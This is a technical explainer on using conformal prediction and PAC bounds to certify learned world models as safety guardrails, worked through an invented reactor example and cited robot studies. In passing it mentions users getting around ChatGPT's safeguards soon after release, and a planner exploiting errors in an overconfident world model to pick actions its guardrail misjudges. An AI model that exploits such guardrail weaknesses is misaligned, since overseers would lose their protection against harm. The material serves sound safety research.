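# Conformal Prediction and PAC-Style Guarantees for Learned World Models

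## What a wrapper around a world model is asked to do

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting error bounds on the outputs of a predictive model. It compares the model's predictions with what happened, on data kept out of training, and uses the size of the errors to set a margin around the next prediction. Related methods give "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees, which put an upper bound on an error rate and specify the chance that the bound is wrong. Neither method requires the model to be accurate, which makes both attractive in AI safety, where the model is often a large neural network that nobody can analyse directly.

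Suppose an AI system proposes the feed rate, coolant flow and heating schedule for the next run of a chemical reactor. A neural network trained on records of earlier runs predicts the peak temperature those settings will produce. In this example, harm means only a peak above 180 °C. The reactor and all its numbers are invented. For one proposed combination of settings, the network predicts 168 °C. Can anyone certify that this combination is safe?

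A learned world model is fitted to data and predicts what will follow from an action in a given situation. Its prediction alone does not show how far off it might be. A prediction that leaves twelve degrees of room before a limit is comfortable if the model usually misses by two degrees and reckless if it misses by twenty. A wrapper is a calibration procedure that attaches a tested margin to the outputs of a finished model without changing the model. For safety, that margin needs to support a certificate, meaning a stated bound on harm together with all the assumptions on which the bound depends.

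### Guaranteed safe AI

The fullest statement of the demand for certificates of this kind comes from a research programme called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) builds the programme from three components. The world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a quantitative guarantee.

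In the reactor, the specification could require that the probability of the peak temperature exceeding 180 °C be at most α, where the risk level α is the probability of error or harm that the plant will tolerate. The verifier calculates from the network's output a number that the plant can compare with α, and a guardrail then releases or blocks the proposed setting. Without a world model, a verifier could check only properties of the proposal itself, such as whether the coolant flow never drops below some minimum. It could not check whether the vessel would overheat, because that requires predicting the outcome.

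The guarantee may be a formal proof that the system always meets the specification, or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of such a bound that converges to the right value as computing time grows. This is much weaker, because it guarantees nothing about the estimate at any given time. A wrapper is meant to provide the upper bound on probability.

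Why insist on a number at all? Testers who search for failures and find none have not measured how often failures occur. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, and users got around its safety precautions within a day of release. Dalrymple and colleagues set against this the history of bridges: about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. (Better materials and inspection presumably helped too.)

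A world model can include uncertainty about itself, and the verifier can take that uncertainty into account, so that the guarantee weakens where the model is unreliable. This is a fair reply to the objection that the world is too complicated for any model to support a guarantee. But it works only if the stated uncertainty is right, and a learned model can be as wrong about its own reliability as about anything else. The programme is far easier to carry out for a reactor with one temperature and one limit than for the most capable general-purpose systems, where it remains an aspiration. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how those systems will behave.

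### A Bayesian predictor and how it goes wrong

Many machine-learning methods produce models that are confidently wrong in novel situations. One reason is that ordinary training can settle on a single explanation of the data when several fit equally well. A Bayesian predictor keeps many theories in play, where a theory is one complete hypothesis about how the world produces observations. Each theory starts with a prior weight, and the data then raise or lower it. The resulting weights are the posterior:

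P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

The predictor estimates how likely a setting is to overheat the vessel by averaging the answers of all the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system of this kind, the "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Its prior favours short theories, halving a theory's weight for each extra bit of description. Used as a guardrail, the system would block any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold.

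Suppose two theories fit the reactor's records equally well. In the simpler one, heat output rises smoothly with the feed rate, while in the other, a side reaction sets in at high feed rates. The side-reaction theory takes three more bits to write down, so it gets an eighth of the smooth theory's weight, and their posterior probabilities are 1/9 and 8/9. At the proposed setting, the probability of harm is 0.1% under the smooth theory and 40% under the side-reaction theory. The weighted average is about 4.5%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold blocks the run, which it would have allowed based on the smooth theory alone.

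But the 4.5% depends heavily on the prior. If the side reaction had taken ten extra bits to describe, its weight would have been about one in a thousand and the average about 0.14%, which passes. The reactor would be the same, and the result would differ only because of the language used to write the theories down. More data from runs at high feed rates, where the two theories disagree, would correct the mistake, but careful operators avoid those runs.

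The true theory may also be missing from the set. Suppose deposits slowly build up in the cooling jacket and no theory represents deposits. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) observe in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that in such cases, as independent observations accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the theories with the smallest relative entropy to the truth. Roughly, these are the theories that best predict the kind of data already collected, but a theory can predict ordinary runs very well and still be badly wrong about dangerous ones. To derive an upper bound on the probability of harm, the paper assumes that the truth has positive prior weight, an assumption called realizability.

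Computation adds another source of error. Exact Bayesian learning is usually intractable, so a neural network has to approximate the posterior and the averages taken over it. The Scientist AI proposal compares the search for good theories to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. The network may miss a mountain, or find one and get its shape wrong. Bengio and colleagues expect these errors to shrink with more computing power, but convergence in the limit does not establish how large the errors are in the network a plant has installed today.

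Such errors matter because predictions guide actions. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. In tests on agents built from language models, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that relying more heavily on a world model's predictions did not steadily improve safety. The benefit varied with the model and the environment, and sometimes came with more unfinished tasks.

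The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues leaves open how a guardrail should correct conservatively for a learned predictor's approximation error. The Scientist AI proposal sketches an answer, citing a tutorial on conformal prediction. It would put a confidence interval around the estimated probability of harm and apply a stricter threshold where the estimate is uncertain. This is difficult because engineers cannot observe a probability and compare it with the estimate, as they can with a temperature.

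### Two families of wrapper

A wrapper does not have to identify whether the prior, the set of theories or the computation is at fault, because all three kinds of error contribute to the gap between predicted and measured temperature on the runs used for checking.

In conformal prediction, the engineers set aside a calibration set, say 500 logged runs that played no part in training. For each run they compute a score, a number for how badly the outcome disagrees with the prediction. The absolute error in degrees will do. For a new setting the wrapper then returns a prediction set, which contains every temperature whose score would not be unusually large by the standard of those 500. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, state the resulting guarantee, marginal coverage, as

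P(the true outcome lies in the prediction set) ≥ 1 − α

where the probability averages over new cases and over calibration sets. It is a statement about runs in general. Coverage for one particular setting, which is what the operator at the controls would like to have, is conditional coverage, and marginal coverage does not imply it.

Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published the first version of conformal prediction in 1998, and a form closer to today's followed a year later. In 2002, Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues added the split version, which fits the model once and calibrates it on separate data. This avoids retraining a large network for every new prediction. Researchers now apply conformal prediction to learned world models that control machines. For example, *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) combines it with robust control to give probabilistic safety guarantees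 for plans made inside such a model.

PAC guarantees are older and come from a different question. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked which concepts a machine can learn, without explicit programming, in a reasonable number of steps. The definition, as a later summary also titled *A theory of the learnable* (2018) restates it, covers every distribution from which the examples might come. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the learning algorithm must find a program that is wrong on at most a fraction 1/h of cases. The "probably" is the chance that the examples were representative, and the "approximately" is the small error that remains. Valiant used one number, h, for both. Later usage separates them, and a PAC guarantee then has the form

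P(error rate ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

where the outer probability is over the draw of the data. The confidence parameter δ is the tolerated probability that the data were misleading and the bound is false. Imagine a hundred plants, each calibrating its own copy of the network on its own runs, with α at 1% and δ at 5%. On average, at most five of them hold a bound that is false, and nothing in their paperwork tells them so. Marginal coverage gives no such limit on the number of unlucky plants, because good calibration sets can make up for bad ones in the average.

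The PAC wrapper addresses a narrower problem than Valiant's theory. It bounds the error rate of one fixed, already trained predictor using cases the predictor has not seen. This problem is much easier, and its difficulty does not depend on the size of the network.

### What "distribution-free" still assumes

Both kinds of guarantee are distribution-free, meaning that they do not depend on the shape of the data's distribution. They hold whether reactor temperatures follow a bell curve, form two humps or have a long tail. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that conformal coverage also holds at any sample size and for any model. A poor model, however, produces larger prediction sets, which can even become infinite. If the network's errors require a margin of 40 degrees on either side, the wrapper returns 128 to 208 °C for the proposed setting. This interval is valid, but a plant with a limit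 of 180 °C cannot use it to determine whether the setting is safe.

Conformal prediction is distribution-free, but it still assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case could be put in any order without changing their joint probability. Its coverage guarantee follows from this assumption by counting. Suppose engineers take 501 runs from one season, shuffle the records, calibrate on 500 and predict the one left over. Every order is equally likely, so exchangeability holds. The left-over run is therefore as likely as any other to have the largest error, and the chance that its error exceeds all 500 others is at most 1 in 501.

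Exchangeable cases need not be independent. If all 501 runs draw on a single drum of feedstock of unknown purity, one hot run makes another more probable, yet no order of the runs is more probable than any other. (The usual PAC bounds do ask for independence, with every case drawn from the same distribution.)

Now suppose the catalyst ages over the season and the network's errors grow as it does. The engineers calibrate on the first 500 runs and predict the next one. A sequence with its large errors at the end is more probable than the same sequence reversed, so the errors are not exchangeable. The newest run has a greater than 1 in 501 chance of having the largest error so far, and the margin calculated from the earlier runs may be too narrow.

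### Where the guarantee runs into trouble

The ageing catalyst is an example of changed conditions. A new supplier or warmer cooling water would have a similar effect. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. That record suggests the failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only until other drivers get used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them. They add that powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations, and that a safety argument should therefore assume conditions will change.

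Even if the chemistry stays constant, having an AI choose the new settings can make the calibration invalid, because human operators chose the logged runs. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) measured how a change of policy, the rule for choosing actions, can affect coverage. They used a released world model that predicts what a robot arm's camera will see next, along with 192 recorded movements of a real arm. They calibrated on a mix weighted towards small movements and tested on a mix weighted towards large ones, where the model makes larger errors. The model and physics stayed the same. Prediction sets built for 90% coverage contained the truth 90.2% of the time with no shift and 55.0% of the time under the strongest shift. They created the shift by reweighting old recordings, so no planner chose the movements.

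A real planner could do worse because it searches. If an AI compares ten thousand settings and picks the one with the best yield among those predicted to stay cool, it will tend to choose a setting whose temperature the network underestimates. Bengio and colleagues describe the same effect in planning with an overconfident world model, where the search finds "false treasures" that exist only in the model.

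Finally, the harms that matter most may never appear in the data. Suppose none of the 500 calibration runs exceeded 180 °C. If the true rate of overheating is one run in 100,000, the probability of seeing no overheating in 500 runs is 99.5%. If the rate is one in 5,000, the probability is still about 90%. The calibration data therefore hardly distinguish these two reactors, although one overheats twenty times as often as the other. Setting a stricter bound doesn't help, because with 500 calibration runs and α below 1 in 501, the conformal prediction set contains every possible temperature. Stricter bounds need more runs, and operators cannot overheat the vessel on purpose to collect examples.

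## Calibrating a black-box predictor, step by step

Split conformal prediction treats the predictor as a black box. Engineers run it on a set of cases, record how far off each prediction was, and then sort and count these errors.

### The procedure

For coverage of at least 1 − α, the steps are:

1. Hold out n cases as the calibration set and train the predictor on the rest.
2. Run the predictor on each of the n cases and compute the score, here the absolute error in degrees.
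3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the cutoff.
4. For a new case, return every outcome whose score would be no larger than the cutoff.

Suppose the reactor's engineers hold out 1,000 runs and choose α = 0.1. Then (n + 1)(1 − α) is 900.9, which rounds up to 901, so the cutoff is the 901st smallest error. In this invented data, the network's error is below 3 °C on half of the runs and 31 °C on the worst, and the 901st smallest error is 9.9 °C. The network predicts 168 °C for the proposed setting, so the prediction set runs from 158.1 to 177.9 °C.

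The formula uses n + 1 even though there are only n calibration scores. Paoletti (2025), in *Conformal prediction for reliable AI*, explains that the extra place belongs to the new case. Its score is still unknown, so the calculation assumes the worst and sets it to infinity. With ten calibration runs and a 90% coverage target, the formula picks the tenth smallest error, which gives coverage of 10/11, or 91%. The ninth smallest would give only 9/11, or 82%. With 1,000 runs, the correction hardly matters.

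### Why the guarantee holds

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) reproduces the proof, which uses only the ranks of the scores. We sort the new run's score together with the 1,000 calibration scores. If the runs are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,001 positions.

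The prediction set contains the true temperature exactly when the new score is no larger than the cutoff. That happens exactly when the new score lands in one of the first 901 positions, because it then pushes the old 901st score up to position 902. The probability is therefore 901/1,001, or in general

P(the true outcome lies in the prediction set) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding up adds less than one to k, so coverage is also below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). For the reactor, it lies between 90% and 90.1%. The upper limit shows that the method covers at most slightly more often than required. Ties can only raise coverage, but they can raise it past the upper limit, for example if the thermometer reads only whole degrees and dozens of runs share the cutoff value.

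This argument does not depend on the network's accuracy. Suppose the engineers replace the network with a rule that predicts 150 °C for every setting. Logged peaks range from 100 to 178 °C, and the 901st smallest error is now 34 °C, so the wrapper returns 116 to 184 °C for every setting. This interval contains the true peak for 90% of runs, as promised, but it is useless for deciding which setting to run because it never changes and includes temperatures on both sides of the limit.

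Angelopoulos and Bates consider an even worse score, one that is pure random noise. The prediction set is then a random sample of all possible outcomes, just large enough to contain the true one 90% of the time. Because conformal coverage will be about right whatever predictor and score engineers use, they have to judge a predictor by the size of its sets.

### What the average hides

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, but a plant usually has only one. If its 1,000 runs happened to be easy to predict, the cutoff will be too low for every prediction until someone recalibrates.

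The spread has an exact form. For a fixed calibration set, coverage is the share of future runs whose error is at most 9.9 °C. Replace each calibration error by the share of all runs that have a smaller error. If the runs are independent and there are no ties, these shares behave like 1,000 random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Coverage is the 901st smallest of them, and the 901st smallest of 1,000 such numbers follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1:

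coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k) = Beta(901, 100)

Across calibration sets of 1,000 cases, coverage has a mean of 90.0% and a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. Nearly half of these sets give coverage below 90%, and one in twenty gives less than about 88.4%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend roughly 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes because coverage then typically falls between 88% and 92%. With 100 cases, the standard deviation is about three percentage points.

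This result is much older than conformal prediction. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, connects it to the theory of tolerance limits, which are ranges meant to contain a stated share of a population, and to work by Samuel Wilks in 1941. ("Inductive" is Vovk's word for the split version.)

Vovk also tried the method on a collection of 4,601 emails, with 999 calibration cases and a target error rate of 5%. Over eight random divisions of the data, the error rate on 1,000 test emails ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%, with an average of 5.75%. The calibration sets and test sets, both finite samples, contribute similar amounts to this spread. Even so, 7.7% is somewhat high. Vovk judged that the results did not grossly violate the theory and reported that other random divisions usually produced fewer errors.

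### A stricter cutoff

To rely on its own calibration set, a plant needs a PAC guarantee, under which the error rate exceeds α with probability at most δ. The procedure is the same except for the position of the cutoff.

Let m be the margin that exactly 10% of all future runs would exceed. Nobody knows m, but the chosen cutoff is too small only if it falls below m. Suppose the engineers use the 916th smallest error. For this to be below m, at most 84 of the 1,000 calibration runs can have errors of m or more. Each run independently has a 10% chance of such an error, so the expected number is 100, and the chance of 84 or fewer comes from the binomial distribution:

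P(Binomial(1,000, 0.1) ≤ 84) ≈ 4.9%

This just meets δ = 0.05. Using the 915th error as the cutoff would leave 85 runs above it and raise the chance of failure to about 6%.

Vovk proved this guarantee for any split conformal predictor. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (Park, Matni and colleagues, 2020) derives an equivalent bound from learning theory and turns it into an algorithm. The algorithm finds the largest number of calibration misses that keeps the binomial probability below δ, then shrinks the prediction sets until they miss exactly that many cases.

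Vovk also gives a simpler recipe based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value. It replaces α in the ordinary procedure with α − √(ln(1/δ)/2n), which for the reactor is about 0.061. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, still uses this form because it is easy to combine with other bounds. The convenience has a price, shown here with invented errors:

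| Guarantee | Cutoff | Margin | Prediction set | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, α = 0.1 | 901st | 9.9 °C | 158.1–177.9 °C | 90.0% |
| PAC, α = 0.1, δ = 0.05, exact binomial | 916th | 10.6 °C | 157.4–178.6 °C | 91.5% |
| PAC, α = 0.1, δ = 0.05, Hoeffding | 940th | 12.1 °C | 155.9–180.1 °C | 93.9% |

The exact calculation adds 0.7 °C to the margin. Hoeffding's inequality adds 2.2 °C, which pushes the interval past the 180 °C limit even though the reactor and the network are unchanged.

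Park and colleagues compared their bound with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound, a looser, general-purpose bound from learning theory. On 20,000 images, with a target error rate of 1% and δ of one in 100,000, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound could not produce valid sets. It would also fail for the reactor, because with 1,000 runs it requires a safety allowance of about 11 percentage points, which exceeds the plant's 10% tolerance.

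When the calculation is exact, greater confidence widens the margin only slightly. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% moves the reactor's cutoff from the 916th error to the 929th, and the margin from 10.6 to 11.3 °C. Cutting α from 10% to 1% while keeping δ at 5% moves the cutoff to the 996th error, and the margin to 23 °C. Park and colleagues also found that the size of the sets depended far more on the error rate than on the confidence. One of their tests used 5,000 simulated runs to calibrate a learned world model, a network that predicts the next 20 steps of a simulated running robot.

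Given these tradeoffs, a plant that calibrates once and then relies on the result for months has little reason to settle for the average guarantee. That guarantee makes more sense for someone who recalibrates constantly and cares about the long-run total of errors, or who has very few cases. At α = 0.1, the average guarantee gives a finite margin with nine calibration runs, while the PAC version with δ = 0.05 requires 29. The PAC calculation also requires independent cases, and as Vovk notes, shuffling a fixed set of records makes them exchangeable but not necessarily independent.

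### The error rate of a fixed rule

Sometimes the margin is fixed in advance. Suppose the plant's operating manual prescribes a margin of 17 °C, and the engineers want to know how often the true peak falls outside it. Each run is then either a miss or not, and the engineers use the number of misses to bound the miss rate.

If a fixed rule makes j errors on n independent fresh cases, its true error rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than

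the largest p for which P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ j) ≥ δ.

This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, the largest error rate at which the probability of seeing this few misses or fewer is at least δ. With 20 misses in 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the observed error rate is 2% and the bound is about 2.9%. Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound of 5.9%.

Here the engineers use the calculation behind the 916th score in reverse, fixing the margin first and then counting the misses in the data. Earlier, they fixed the number of misses at 84 and used the data to set the margin. With 84 misses, the Clopper–Pearson formula gives a bound just under 10%. Vovk remarks that researchers have found this simple hold-out estimate surprisingly hard to beat.

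The bound applies to any yes/no error, including a guardrail releasing a run that it should have blocked. The engineers have to fix the rule before anyone looks at the data. If they test ten rules on the same runs at δ = 5% and report the one with the best bound, the chance that at least one of the ten bounds is false could be as high as 40% if the failures are independent, and up to 50% in the worst case. The simplest fix is to divide δ by the number of rules, which means testing each of the ten at 0.5%.

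The PAC procedure needs no such correction to choose a margin, even though there are infinitely many possible margins. Widening the margin never adds misses, so one comparison with the unknown m is enough for every margin.

### Which score to use

Any score that the engineers fix without looking at the calibration data gives valid coverage. The choice of score determines the shape of the sets and how their width varies between settings. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues call it the most important decision in applying the method.

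The absolute error gives every setting the same margin, which is crude for a reactor that behaves predictably at low feed rates and erratically at high ones. One remedy is to train a second model to predict the size of the error and divide by it:

score = |measured − predicted| / expected error

Suppose the 901st of these scores is 2.3. At a familiar setting, where the second model predicts an error of 2 °C, the margin is 4.6 °C. If it predicts an error of 6 °C at the proposed setting, the margin there is 13.8 °C, and the interval runs from 154.2 to 181.8 °C. With the absolute error as the score, the interval for the same setting stayed below 180 °C. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that an expected error need not be proportional to the 90th percentile of the error, so multiplying it by a constant may give too much margin at some settings and too little at others.

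They generally prefer conformalized quantile regression, which Yaniv Romano and colleagues introduced in 2019. Instead of one temperature, the network predicts two: a low one that the true peak should fall below 5% of the time, and a high one that it should exceed 5% of the time. Training needs only a different penalty for errors. For the high prediction, each degree by which the true peak exceeds it costs 0.95, and each degree by which the peak falls short costs 0.05, so the network learns to aim high. The score is the distance from the true peak to the nearer of the two predictions, counted as positive outside the range and negative inside:

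score = max(low − measured, measured − high)

If the network predicts a range of 160 to 175 °C and the cutoff is 2.1, the wrapper widens the range to 157.9–177.1 °C. A cutoff of −1 would narrow the range to 161–174 °C. The network determines how the width varies across settings, and calibration corrects all the ranges by the same amount.

The reactor doesn't need the lower limit, because a vessel that runs cooler than predicted harms nobody. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) describes a one-sided version for dangers such as floods, where only high values matter. The score is the measured value minus a predicted upper quantile, and the method sets no lower limit on the prediction set. The same idea works with plain signed errors. If the network's errors are equally likely to be hot or cold, the 901st smallest signed error in the invented data is about 6.9 °C. This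 gives an upper limit of 174.9 °C for the peak with the same 90% coverage, 3 °C lower than the top of the two-sided interval.

Another score uses a Bayesian predictor, which gives a probability density over temperatures, averaged over its theories. The score is minus the density at the measured temperature, so the prediction set contains every temperature whose density is high enough. In the earlier example with a smooth theory and a side-reaction theory, the set could have two pieces, perhaps 161–172 °C and 188–197 °C, which an interval around a single prediction could not show. Angelopoulos and Bates report that these sets have the smallest average size of any with the same coverage, provided the Bayesian model is right and some technical conditions hold. If the model is wrong, the sets may be larger than necessary, but calibration still ensures the coverage.

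More elaborate scores do not always produce narrower intervals. Colombo compared several on public data sets at a target of 95% coverage, averaging over ten random splits of the data. For predicting the noise made by aircraft wing sections, conformalized quantile regression gave intervals almost 50% wider than the plain absolute error did (21.0 against 14.2), with nearly the same coverage. On crime-rate data, its intervals were again slightly wider than those from the plain error, while dividing by the expected error made them about 15% narrower. These data sets are small, and a good score should also make intervals wider where the risk is greater, which average width does not measure. Still, a plant would do well to try the plain error first, and to compare scores on data that it will not use for calibration.

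### Dividing the data

Each run used for calibration leaves one fewer for training the network. A larger training set gives smaller errors and thus narrower sets, while a larger calibration set makes coverage steadier and reduces the extra coverage needed for a PAC guarantee. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee with 100 calibration runs requires the 96th smallest error as the cutoff, so average coverage is 95%, well above the plant's 90% target. Average coverage falls to 91.5% with 1,000 runs and 90.5% with 10,000, so most of the benefit comes from the first 1,000.

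Vovk used 2,602 of the emails for training, 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. For a plant with 6,000 logged runs, the same proportions would give about 3,400 for training, 1,300 for calibration and 1,300 for testing. Any extra fitting step needs its own data or a share of the training set. Park and colleagues used a second, smaller training set to adjust their networks' overconfident probabilities with a single number, then calibrated on a third set. The prediction sets would have been valid without this adjustment, but it made the largest ones noticeably smaller.

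Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, does not divide the data. For each possible outcome, it adds the new case to the training set with that outcome, retrains the model, and checks whether the case looks out of place among the others. To cover 100 to 260 °C in steps of a tenth of a degree, the plant would have to retrain its network about 1,600 times for each proposed setting, which is impractical for a large network.

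### Mistakes that void the guarantee

The worst mistake is to compute the scores on training data. A large network partly memorises the runs it has seen, so its errors on them are smaller than on new runs. Suppose the 901st error on the training runs is 2 °C. The wrapper would then return 166 to 170 °C for the proposed setting. With the invented errors used here, an interval that wide would contain the true peak on only about 37% of new runs. A milder form of this problem occurs when near-copies of a run, such as two records of the same batch, are divided between the training and calibration data.

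Tuning on the calibration set does less damage but is easier to overlook. Suppose the engineers train twenty equally good networks with independent errors, calibrate each on the same 1,000 runs, and keep the one with the smallest margin. That margin is the smallest only by chance, and average coverage drops from 90% to about 88%. Using the calibration runs to decide when to stop training, or to fit the model of expected error, breaks the same rule. Angelopoulos and colleagues' proof for the split method treats the score as a fixed function, which it isn't if the calibration data helped to shape it.

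Cleaning the data can be just as harmful. If an engineer removes the 50 largest errors because they "must be sensor faults", 950 runs remain, and the new cutoff is the 856th smallest error of the original 1,000. If the removed errors came from real overheating or real mistakes by the network, coverage is about 85.5%. The engineer has to write down the rules for discarding records beforehand, and those rules must not depend on the network's error.

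The plant must also choose α before seeing the result. If the interval at 90% coverage ends at 181 °C and somebody lowers the target to 85% so that the setting passes, the stated 85% no longer describes the plant's actual procedure, which was to keep lowering the target until the interval fitted.

A test set can catch many of these errors, as well as programming bugs, if the engineers don't use it until the end. The measured coverage will vary around 90%. With 1,000 calibration runs and 1,000 test runs, its standard deviation is about 1.3 percentage points, according to the formula in Angelopoulos and Bates. A result of 88% is therefore within normal variation, but 80% means something has gone wrong.

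## Turning coverage into a bound on harm

Coverage describes the prediction set, but the plant's certificate requires the probability that the vessel exceeds 180 °C. The simplest way to link the two is to have the guardrail release a proposed run only if its prediction set contains no temperature above 180 °C.

Suppose the guardrail releases a run under this rule and the vessel then overheats. Every temperature in the set was at or below 180 °C, so the true peak lay outside the set. Every run that is both released and harmful is therefore a miss by the wrapper, and misses have a probability of at most α:

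P(released and harmful) ≤ P(the true outcome lies outside the prediction set) ≤ α

The proof works for any predictor, any score and any definition of harm that the engineers can check against the prediction set. The bound on harm holds under the same conditions as the coverage guarantee behind it, whether that guarantee is average or PAC.

Only the upper limit matters here, so the engineers use signed errors. At α = 10%, the upper limit for the proposed setting was 174.9 °C, so the guardrail would release it, but few plants would accept a bound of one harmful run in ten. At α = 1%, the cutoff is the 991st smallest signed error, which is 16.8 °C in the invented data. This raises the upper limit to 184.8 °C, so the guardrail blocks the run and releases only settings with a predicted peak of 163.2 °C or less. The PAC version with δ = 5% uses the 996th smallest error, 20.8 °C, which lowers this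 threshold to 159.2 °C.

The bound is often loose because many misses do no harm. If the network predicts 150 °C and the peak reaches 170 °C, the wrapper has missed but the vessel is undamaged. The bound can also be uninformative. If only one proposal in 200 would overheat the vessel, a guardrail that releases every proposal already keeps the rate of "released and harmful" proposals below 1%.

### Three statements about harm

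Suppose an AI proposes 10,000 runs, of which 200 would overheat the vessel. The guardrail releases 500 runs, including 100 of the harmful ones. These invented counts give three very different rates:

| Statement | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and release | 100 of 10,000 proposed runs | 1% |
| Harm given release | 100 of 500 released runs | 20% |
| Release given harm | 100 of 200 harmful runs | 50% |

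The rule based on prediction sets bounds only harm and release. Dividing by the release rate gives

P(harm given release) = P(harm and release) / P(release) ≤ α / P(release)

If α is 1% and the guardrail releases 5% of proposals, up to 20% of the released runs may be harmful. The coverage guarantee does not exclude this worst case, in which every miss falls on a released run and overheats the vessel. To lower the bound on the harmful share of released runs to 1% at the same release rate, the plant would need α = 0.05%. The prediction sets are then infinite unless the plant has at least 1,999 calibration runs. Even with enough runs, the wider margin would lower the release rate, which would raise the bound again.

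A plant that budgets for accidents needs the probability that a proposal is both harmful and released, since multiplying it by the number of proposals gives the expected number of harmful runs. An operator about to start a released run needs the probability of harm given release. The probability of release given harm measures how often the guardrail misses a harmful proposal, and a certificate that reports only this rate doesn't show how often harmful proposals arrive.

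### Calibrating on harmful cases alone

The engineers can bound release given harm directly by calibrating the guardrail's threshold only on harmful cases. The reactor's logs contain no overheated runs, so suppose the engineers produce 50 in a small test vessel built to survive them. They have to assume that these runs are exchangeable with the harmful runs the full-size reactor would have.

For each of the 50 harmful runs, the guardrail estimates the probability of harm from the settings alone. The engineers sort the estimates from smallest to largest and set the threshold at the one in position ⌊α(m + 1)⌋, where m is the number of harmful runs and the brackets mean rounding down. The guardrail releases a proposal only if its estimate is below this threshold. With m = 50 and α = 12%, the threshold is the sixth smallest estimate. By the same ranking argument as for coverage, the guardrail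 releases a new harmful run with probability 6/51, or 11.8%. The lowest rate this method can guarantee with 50 harmful runs is 1/51, about 2%, and a 1% rate requires 99 harmful runs.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested a guardrail of this kind on a real robot arm. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and more than five spilled grains counted as harm. One world model received only camera images. A second also received data from a touch sensor on the gripper, which helps tell a full bottle from an empty one. Before calibration, the camera-only model estimated the probability of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one.

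Kim and colleagues calibrated each guardrail on 50 spills, with a target miss rate of 12%. The resulting threshold was an estimated spill probability of 2% for the camera-only model and 24% for the model with touch. In new trials with 50 full bottles, each guardrail allowed seven spills, or 14%, which is well within chance variation of the target. With 50 empty bottles, the camera-only guardrail allowed 18% of the pours and the one with touch allowed 60%. Calibration gave both models the same miss rate, but the weaker camera-only model blocked many more safe pours.

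The rate of release given harm is not enough for an operator, because the share of released pours that spill also depends on how many bottles are full. Half of the bottles in the trials were full, and spills made up 7 of the 16 pours that the camera-only guardrail released (44%) and 7 of the 37 that the guardrail with touch released (19%). In a kitchen where one bottle in 50 is full, those shares would be about 1.6% and 0.5%.

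Harmful examples are scarce, and holding some back for calibration leaves fewer to learn from. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using full conformal prediction. A person watches a robot and stops it when it becomes unsafe, and the system then flags any new state that is close enough to one of those stopping points. Full conformal prediction usually requires retraining, but this nearest-neighbour rule does not, and Feldman and colleagues prove that a single distance threshold, computed in advance, is enough. The method works with about 25 unsafe examples. Its guarantee covers only missed failures, so if the examples are scattered widely, the system may flag most safe states too.

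### Limiting the expected loss

A peak of 181 °C might spoil a batch, while 230 °C could destroy the vessel. A yes/no definition of harm treats both peaks the same. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the conformal guarantee from the probability of a miss to the expected loss, where the loss is a number that measures how bad each outcome is.

The engineers choose a loss with a known maximum B and a dial λ that makes the guardrail more cautious. Here λ is the margin added to the predicted temperature. The loss is the number of degrees by which the true peak exceeds the upper limit, divided by 20 and capped at 1, so an excess of 5 °C counts as 0.25. For each value of λ, they compute the average loss on the n calibration runs and choose the smallest λ for which

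n/(n + 1) × average loss + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 1,000 runs, B = 1 and α = 1%, the average calibration loss must be at most about 0.9%. In the invented data, meeting this limit requires a margin of 10.6 °C.

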